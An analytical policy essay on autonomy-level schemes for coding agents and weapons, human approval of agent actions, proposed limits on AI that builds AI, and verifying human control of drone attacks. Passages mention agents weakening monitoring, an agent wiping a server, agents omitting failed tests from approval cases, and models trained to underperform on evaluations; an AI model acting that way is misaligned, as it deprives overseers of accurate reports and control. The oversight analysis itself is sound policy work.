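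*Separating Capability from Permission*, a scheme from ExxonMobil, gives each agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. Advanced coding agents get 4 out of 5 for capability, which caps their permission at 4, and a risk review may then set it lower. The paper criticises Feng and colleagues for offering no method of weighing what could go wrong at each level. Its permission level 3 covers actions that a person approves, actions that someone can reverse, and unapproved actions with some other safeguard. Saving changes to a code repository counts as reversible, while sending commands to a chemical plant does not. Grouping all three kinds of action is sensible for a company deciding what to allow, but it has a drawback for a prohibition because an agent at level 3 may or may not need anyone's consent.

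Some scales make an agent's autonomy level depend partly on its competence, which is a problem for a ban based on those levels. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a level 2 agent acts alone on well-defined parts of a task, and a level 3 agent can also decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied this scale to agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves. It placed them at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. A ban starting at level 3 would therefore allow these agents but forbid more competent ones that could tell when to hand back control.

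Smakman, Soder and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy*, use levels to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. They borrow from British road law, which moves responsibility from the driver to the company behind the car once the car drives itself. Interface's later policy brief, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), suggests that users should generally be responsible for agents at levels 1 to 3, and that responsibility should move towards developers at levels 4 and 5. The brief says the British system uses levels, but the 2024 Act has a single test for self-driving.

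A coding agent shows the main difficulty with this. Suppose a programmer turns off the permission prompts and the agent then wipes a client's server. Turning off the prompts raised the agent's autonomy level, so a crude version of the rule would blame the programmer less for the choice that caused the damage. Interface recognises this danger and wants users to remain responsible for deciding to deploy a highly autonomous agent. It also points out that agents don't need official authorisation of the kind Britain requires for self-driving vehicles.

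### One agent in five settings

Consider a programmer who uses the same coding agent, with the same model, in five ways:

1. **Chat only.** The programmer describes a bug and the model suggests a fix. The programmer copies it into the file and runs it.
2. **Approval of each command.** The agent reads the project and proposes edits and commands, but none of them goes ahead until the programmer says yes.
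3. **Automatic approval of some commands.** A standing rule lets the agent run the project's tests without asking. It still asks about everything else.
4. **An unattended overnight run.** The programmer sets a goal, turns off the prompts and goes home.
5. **A run that starts further agents.** The agent divides the night's work among five new agents and collects their results.

The table gives each setting's rating on five schemes. The ratings are judgments, since the schemes' definitions can be interpreted in different ways. A range is given where the decision was closest.

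| Setting | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only (0–5) | *Separating Capability from Permission*, permission (1–5) | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Lowest |
| Approval of each command | 5 | 1–2 | 2 | 3 | Highest |
| Automatic approval of some | 5 or 7 | 3–4 | 3 | 3–4 | Highest |
| Unattended overnight | 7 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4 | Highest |
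| Starting further agents | 7–8 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | Highest |

The model is the same in every row, so no single row could give its level. The first four schemes order the settings in the same direction but differ on where a given number falls. A ban on "Level 4 or above" would forbid chatting about code on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer recommends an option, but would cover only the later settings on the other three numbered scales. Mitchell and colleagues' scheme jumps from its lowest level to its highest as soon as the agent can run the code it writes, and after that it gives the same level whether the programmer checks every line or is asleep.

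Standing rules can make the third setting less supervised than it looks. A rule for "run anything that begins with *python*" looks similar to a narrow rule like "run the tests", but a Python script can do almost anything on the computer that the programmer could. The setting still looks supervised because prompts for other commands keep appearing.

The fourth setting has two versions in Claude Code. The programmer can bypass permission checks altogether or leave them to auto mode's reviewing model. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because programmers can't leave a large task running if the agent keeps stopping for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the autonomous-driving company Nuro uses auto mode to run agents overnight, and engineers review the code in the morning. The engineers have a say in whether the company uses the code,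 but not in which commands the agents run to produce it.

In the fifth setting, it becomes unclear who the user is, because a user in Feng and colleagues' scheme can be another AI. If the five new agents ask the first one before every step, each is at level 1 or 2 with respect to its user, even though no person is awake. If the agents sent all their requests to the programmer instead, the requests could easily arrive faster than one person can review them.

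### A session that changes level

A programmer can also move through several settings in a single session. Suppose a programmer starts at 2 p.m. by asking the agent to explain some old code. At 3 p.m. the agent begins making changes, and the programmer approves each one. At 5 p.m. the programmer gets tired of approving test runs and adds a standing rule that allows them. At 6 p.m. the programmer switches to auto mode with Shift+Tab and leaves.

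At 1 a.m., the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row. Anthropic explains that Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three consecutive blocks or 20 in one session. Nobody is there to answer, so the agent waits until the programmer returns at 9 a.m.

This fallback is a good safety feature, but it makes the session hard to classify at a single level. The session counts as a chat if we go by its first setting. It counts as an unattended run if we go by its highest setting, although a person was closely involved for the first four hours. It counts as a session in which a person approved commands if we go by the setting that lasted longest, because the agent spent eight hours waiting for someone to wake up.

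Rating each action would avoid this problem. A clause could forbid an agent from deleting a production database (the live copy that customers depend on) unless a person has approved that deletion. The clause would apply equally at 3 p.m. and at midnight, and nobody would have to decide what autonomy level the session had reached.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's February study used two sources of data. In Claude Code, researchers could follow an agent through a whole session. The public interface that other companies use to connect to Claude covers many more kinds of agent but shows only single tool calls, which are actions such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented people from reading the underlying records.

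Most uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released better models, which supports the view that autonomy depends on more than capability.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of stretches to about 9%. In the terms used for weapons, experienced users were moving from approving the agent's actions towards letting it act unless they vetoed.

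Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that these users are still watching. That is plausible for someone at a desk, but the study acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An average can't show whether anyone was watching during the sessions that mattered. The study also found that 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest.

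In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

In the same sample, more autonomous actions were not always rated riskier. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of these actions may have been tests or simulations, but the results fit the suspicion that the function matters more than the level of autonomy.

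People seem to have given up more of the approvals since then. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had ever bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for such commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode has been the default on several plans since 14 August, so the February figures probably understate how much coding agents now do without a person's consent.

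### What an approval catches

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Their response to plans is more telling, as they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

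The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles what happened to the operators in older automation experiments, although here the person had to consent each time.

A second check by a person would have added very little. The testers stopped only six commands that the reviewing model let through, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

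These numbers call for caution because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also makes the product that did well, and a default with fewer interruptions is good for its business. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so people who do riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

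Other researchers have found similar habits. Before testing a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants how they dealt with permission requests. Three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants checked actions more closely when they seemed risky or outside the task, and less closely under time pressure. The researchers warn that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

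Approval requests sometimes don't tell users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a prompt may show a short command that runs a setup script without showing what is in the script, so even an attentive person can't judge what it will do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often either arrangement fails.

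A rule requiring a person to approve every command would therefore be easy to obey but would stop few dangerous commands. Anthropic advises lawmakers against such a rule, and evidence from other sources supports that advice. Two narrower requirements look more promising: approval of the plan, which people evidently do read, and approval of irreversible actions only. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 250 actions would ask for approval about twice, which is few enough for a person to think carefully about each request.

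The second requirement depends on recognising an irreversible action before it happens. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for their level 4, where the agent has to know which steps are consequential. A law could name some irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database or transferring money, but it could not list everything a script might do.

The experiment also suggests that lawmakers who want to prevent damage to computer systems might do better to require an AI reviewer than a human one. But many governments want a person to make decisions to kill because a person can be held responsible, and a higher catch rate would not meet that concern.

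### Certificates, public ratings and scores from code

Someone would still have to determine a deployment's level. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, which state the highest level at which an agent may run. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would also run its own private tests. The certificate would be included with the agent's data so that other developers and agents could check it.

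In the proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then more help, until the agent reaches the required success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level.

This test makes an agent's level depend on its capability, even though the scheme was designed to keep the two separate. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent scores 60% alone and 85% when a person approves its main decisions. The test would put it at level 4. But if its scaffold contains no permission checks, nothing prevents the agent from running alone and failing four tasks in ten. For a prohibition, a certifier would need the simpler test of withholding consent and seeing whether the agent acts anyway.

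Certification is also difficult because users can change Claude Code's mode with a keystroke. A certificate covering every mode would have to give the autonomy level of the most permissive one, which would be a poor guide to the autonomy in any particular session. A certifier could instead approve a version with locked settings. Anthropic already lets administrators set a default mode for a whole organisation and turn auto mode off, so a company could probably comply with such a certificate. But a lone programmer who controls all the settings could unlock them at any time.

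*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), compiled by outsiders without such access, rated 30 prominent agents on the scale of Feng and colleagues, as the agents stood at the end of 2025. The 30 comprised 12 chat agents, 13 business workflow platforms and five agents that work mainly through a browser (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Chat agents were rated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. The business platforms each needed two ratings, which fell at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was setting them up and levels 3 to 5 once they were running.

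The researchers worked from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, and ran no experiments. Only 23% of the developers had replied by publication, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents had their own safety document covering matters such as autonomy. Ratings like these are useful for comparing products but would be weak evidence for accusing anyone of breaking a ban.

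In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues tried reading an agent's code instead of running the agent. They scored the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that controls when the model acts and when it stops, for the impact it allows and the oversight it requires. They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications. The main advantage, they say, is that it avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. An inspector could use the method to find out whether a permission check exists at all, which the assisted evaluation can miss.

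Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how people and agents interact. A product with several modes contains the code for all of them, whichever one is on, so an inspector would also need the settings and a record of when they changed. Even those show only what the operators intended. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, so a deployment may not stay at the level its operators assigned.

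## Proposed limits on AI that builds AI

Coding agents also help build their own successors. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared software). The use of AI models to improve the next generation of models is called recursive self-improvement. Scientists, company leaders and the British prime minister have proposed limits on it, but they disagree on what a limit should measure.

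### Why anyone would forbid it

The main argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Such a process could be dangerous in two ways. Models might improve faster than people can test them and build safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as the reason for slowing down. People might also stop understanding how their models work. If one model designs the next, a flaw in the first could carry over to the second, and perhaps nobody would understand the design well enough to notice. An autonomous weapon does its harm in one attack, but here no single step need be harmful, so a ban would have to pick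 out one step in a long process.

There is some evidence of acceleration. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks had improved at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that this was not a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Even a doubled rate would have to keep rising to produce an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

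### The Beijing statement and the Manchester Compact

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* prohibits any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

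The Beijing wording requires "explicit" approval, so a system could not proceed merely because nobody vetoed it. It also requires "assistance", which would rule out even level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer can do all the work once a person has approved it. Level 5 would be allowed only if supplying the chips and electricity counts as assistance.

The statement says that no system should be "able to" do these things, which raises the same difficulty as "capable of" in the Geneva text. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, describes the aim as a prohibition on developing such systems. If "AI system" means the model, a model that could write its own training code would violate the limit even when used for unrelated tasks. If it means the deployment, a company could comply by denying the model access to its own files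 and to the chips it would need.

The word "copy" could also cover too much. A coding agent that starts five more agents is arguably copying itself, and programmers let agents do this every day. The phrase "similar or greater abilities" would let a model build weaker ones without asking, which seems sensible, but someone would then have to measure ability and decide whether, for example, a new model that scores 90% as well as the one that built it is "similar".

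The statement binds no government, but the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office published another statement, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Until governments agree on a text, "oversight" could mean approval, a veto or just a right to receive reports.

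### Thresholds based on how much research AI can do

AI companies have written thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, and one sign would be a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

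These thresholds require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold also calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate ones. Whether a model crosses them doesn't depend on human approval. A model that could do all of an entry-level researcher's work would cross Anthropic's threshold even if it consulted a supervisor at every step.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed one of these limits. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether such an intern equals a mid-career engineer or an entry-level researcher is a matter of opinion, and the first to judge is the company with the strongest interest in the answer. Each company can also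 rewrite its own policy.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on time. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have used models to do for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full" self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it.

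He suggests drawing a line between them with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The company could continue its research during the wait by using its previous model. Suppose the next model would take 100 days to build with the new model's help, and that work goes at 80% of that speed with the old one. In a 60-day wait, the company completes 48 days' worth of work. It then needs 52 more days at full speed, for a total of 112 days, so the wait adds 12 days. If work goes at only half speed with the old model, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when its new model is a big advance, which is desirable in a limit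 of this kind.

Small advances are harder to handle. A company that released ten modest improvements in a row could argue that none was "significantly greater" than the last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, and his group's model still predicted that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

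The clause also depends on the purpose of the research. It forbids using the new model to increase capabilities but seems to allow using it for safety work. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could serve both purposes.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on ability

On the same day as Burnham's statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would tie the first threshold to people's ability to keep monitoring AI models. Altman and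 Brockman's essay does not give a figure for that threshold, name an inspector or set a penalty for companies that ignore it.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

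The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14. Because this small drop accompanied a large change in what the models could do, a treaty limit would need to be precise to at least two decimal places.

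Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two objections. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare scores across companies. More seriously, perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If a rule limited pretraining alone, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have about the same loss (0.904), but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

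An outside body could answer the first objection by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second is harder to answer. The limit could apply to the finished model's results on a wide range of tasks, but companies might then train models to do badly on those tasks, or withhold some training until after the test. Perplexity is a single number that companies already calculate, so it might work as one of several warning signs, but Kaplan's figures make it a poor choice as the only one.

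### What the proposals measure

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI means, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Much of the confusion goes away once the proposals are sorted by what they measure:

| Proposal | What it measures | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Human approval and assistance | Which acts count as copying or improving |
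| Manchester Compact | Human control | The whole text |
| Company thresholds | How much research AI can do, and how fast | How to compare a model with a researcher |
| Amodei's waiting period | Time since a stronger model became available | "Significantly greater" capabilities |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Ability, perhaps by perplexity | The limits and who checks them |

Only a rule about human approval uses a level of automation in the older sense. The Manchester Compact might become such a rule, depending on its text. A waiting period would apply both to a model that asks permission for every command and to one that runs overnight unsupervised. An ability limit would apply even to a model that nobody used for research.

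### Why one level for a laboratory says little

A level scheme for research could run from a laboratory where people do everything to one where AI does everything. Anthropic publishes a measure that comes close to such a scheme. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

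Weighting by time is reasonable for measuring how much labour AI replaces, but not for measuring control. A director might take an hour to decide to start a training run, while engineers might spend thousands of hours writing the code for it. The automated share would therefore rise sharply if agents took over the coding, but hardly change if they took over the decision.

Other milestones also describe steps in ability, without defining an intermediate level by which decisions people keep. OpenAI aims to move from its research intern to an automated researcher by March 2028, and Lifland's group forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will be able to fully automate AI research.

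OpenAI's report of November 2026 shows that a single success rate would hide large differences between tasks. In October, its agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It also varied with the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

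If a laboratory delegated equal numbers of those last two kinds of task, its average success rate would be 52%. If it then delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 68%, even though the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of its improvement.

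The high figure for monitoring matters because a person who watches a run may be the first to notice strange behaviour, even if much of the work is probably routine, such as noticing that a run has crashed. A laboratory could have a modest average and still have handed over the work through which people would learn that something was wrong.

These figures, like those from most tests of agents, don't show whether the agents needed permission to act on the result. The Rundown AI retells an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Claude did nearly all the work but still needed the engineer's approval for the last step.

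### A laboratory where a person signs for every run

A hypothetical laboratory plans a training run on 50,000 chips for 30 days. AI agents wrote the code, chose the data, tested smaller trial models, graded the results and drafted a 40-page case for going ahead. The research director, who must sign off before any run can start, reads the case for two hours and signs.

The proposals would treat this laboratory quite differently:

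| Rule | Would it allow the run? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit human approval and assistance | Probably | The director approved it, though a signature may not count as assistance |
| No more than half of the research by AI | No | Agents did nearly all of the work |
| 60-day wait | Yes, if the agents' model is old enough | The director's part is irrelevant |
| Limit on ability | Uncertain until the run ends | The laboratory can forecast the new model's ability but can't measure it yet |

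Under the approval rule, the laboratory is lawful even if the director understands almost nothing about the run. The agents may leave a failed test out of the case for approval, either by mistake or because training rewarded them for getting proposals accepted. The director wouldn't know to ask about it. A targeting program that filters the officer's options has the same weakness, but in the laboratory the software also writes the reasons for choosing an option.

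Approval can still be useful here. People who use coding agents approve commands by habit, partly because they face so many, but a laboratory might start only a dozen large runs a year, so it can examine each one properly. If the agents wrote 200,000 lines of code and a reviewer can check 400 lines an hour, a full review takes 500 hours, or about a week for a team of 12. That costs little compared with a month's use of 50,000 chips. Nobody could read all the training data, but reviewers could sample it and have separate software search the rest.

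An approval rule for training should therefore say who prepares the case for approval as well as who signs it. People who do not depend on the agents' account could choose the safety tests and see the raw results. They could also use an AI reviewer from another developer, which would be less likely to share the agents' flaws.

A larger gap arises if approval covers only large runs. Agents may run thousands of small experiments to find a better training method before the director sees anything, and the large run then applies whatever they found. The discovery of improvements could therefore become fully automatic. OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas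 to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A drafter who wanted to keep those decisions with people would have to name each one.

### Whom the limits would serve

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust him to set the pace. When Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. As the leader, it had an interest in rules that would stop others from overtaking it.

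This is a fair reason to keep companies from writing or enforcing the rules, and it applies more strongly to voluntary limits than to Amodei's proposed law, which would let an agency lengthen the wait. A limit's wording also affects how much it protects the leading company. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than any existing model's, only a company that surpasses every existing model has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. If it means greater than the same company's last model, the rivals have to wait too. A ceiling on ability would let rivals catch up with the leader but not pass it.

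*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI essay, argues that the essay's "evolving limits" amount to no limits. Downes is right if a company can judge its own safeguards adequate and then move the limit, but the claim goes too far as a general rule, since speed limits also change and still restrict drivers. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI at least calls for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories.

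A company would lose much time to the waiting period only if the new model really did speed up research, which is the situation the rule is for. In the earlier example, the company lost 12 days because the old model was 80% as useful as the new one. If the old model were 98% as useful, the company would lose just over one day. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research may see all these limits as burdens with no benefit, but for the waiting period that objection is weaker than it looks.

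Lifland, by contrast, thinks a wait of a few months is far too short. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough for the slowdown he thinks necessary, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This would limit the total number of experiments that people and agents could run, regardless of who approved them or how clever the model was.

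## Proving to another state that a person decided

Lifland's cap on computing power is easier to check than many other limits on AI, because inspectors can count chips. A person's decision to approve an attack is much harder to check afterwards, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons includes no way to do it. A state could declare that people control its weapons, much as carmakers declare their own cars' levels of driving automation, but its rivals would have little reason to believe it.

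Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to check whether a person decided. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group Sharkey later represented in Geneva. They accepted that nobody can realistically verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. A remotely controlled drone that already finds and tracks targets might need only a software switch to start attacking by itself. Armies would not let foreign inspectors read the code, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that they could install a different version soon after an inspection.

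Inspectors would check, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, describes this as verifying human control rather than the absence of autonomy. The treaty would require a human in the loop for every attack, except for certain defences against incoming projectiles. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text, by contrast, depends on what a weapon can do, which Gubrud and Altmann thought inspectors could not check.

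### From the operator's console to the archive

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

For a drone attack, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
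2. When the operator orders the drone to fire, a "glass box" at the console calculates a fingerprint of the recording around that moment and stores it with the time. The box has an open design, so every party knows how it works.
3. The console sends this fingerprint and time to another glass box on the drone, which also records when the weapon fired and a fingerprint of the drone's own data.
4. The state keeps the recordings. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and collect only the fingerprints and times.
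5. Months later, the organisation asks for the recording of a particular attack, either at random or because something looked suspicious. It calculates the fingerprint again and compares the result with its archive.

Suppose the console logs an order at 14:02:40 and the drone logs a missile launch at 14:02:42. The order could have caused the launch because it came first, which would not be true if the drone had fired at 14:02:38. The console's fingerprint on the drone also shows that the two were in contact. A weapon that fires unless someone vetoes the attack would log a launch with no order before it. The record can therefore distinguish approval from veto, which little other evidence can do.

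The organisation could open a random sample of the recordings instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of attacks had no human order and it examined *k* attacks at random, its chance of finding at least one attack without an order would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1%, examining 300 attacks gives a chance of about 95%.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. But he says the scheme still needs development and testing, as well as special rules for drones that destroy themselves when they attack.

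### What a matching record shows

A matching recording shows that someone gave an order, when they gave it, and what was on the screen. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave the order, although physical keys assigned to the operator and commander would help.

The recording can't show that the operator understood the situation. An operator may study a picture for 20 seconds and still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. A reviewer could measure those 20 seconds but would have to judge whether they were enough. The reviewer could use the archive of times to help judge this without opening a recording. For example, if one console issued 240 orders in an hour, its operator had an average of 15 seconds for each.

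It is even harder to show that the operator could have refused. The proposal covers only attacks, so a request that an operator turned down would leave no fingerprint in the archive. A treaty could require fingerprints of refusals too, which would show whether operators ever refuse, but not how refusing affects their careers.

Designers of AI agents face a similar problem with digital signatures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the "intent gap" because a signature proves that a key delegated authority, but not that the person intended the specific action that followed. More cryptography can't close the gap. It is especially wide when a person approves a general goal and a chain of agents works out the steps, as with the officer who approves the destruction of every vehicle in a valley.

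Gubrud and Altmann proposed separate standards for the operator and the commander to address whether each understood the decision. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target when there are several, and another to fire. A reviewer could easily check this on a recording. The commander would also need enough information to judge the target without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or "preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, this second requirement is impractical, because software processes almost every image from a modern camera or radar. A rule that the commander must see the original image next to the computer's label would be easier to follow.

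### The objection about military secrets

In Geneva in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that the experts' report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Recordings of attacks are also sensitive because they could reveal how good a drone's cameras are and how its crew works.

Gubrud and Altmann propose that the state keep the recordings and choose what to reveal if a recording is requested during an inquiry. A thief who broke into the organisation's archive would find only "strings of gibberish". Altmann would also delay the handover until the information no longer affected the fighting, probably for months but not much more than a year.

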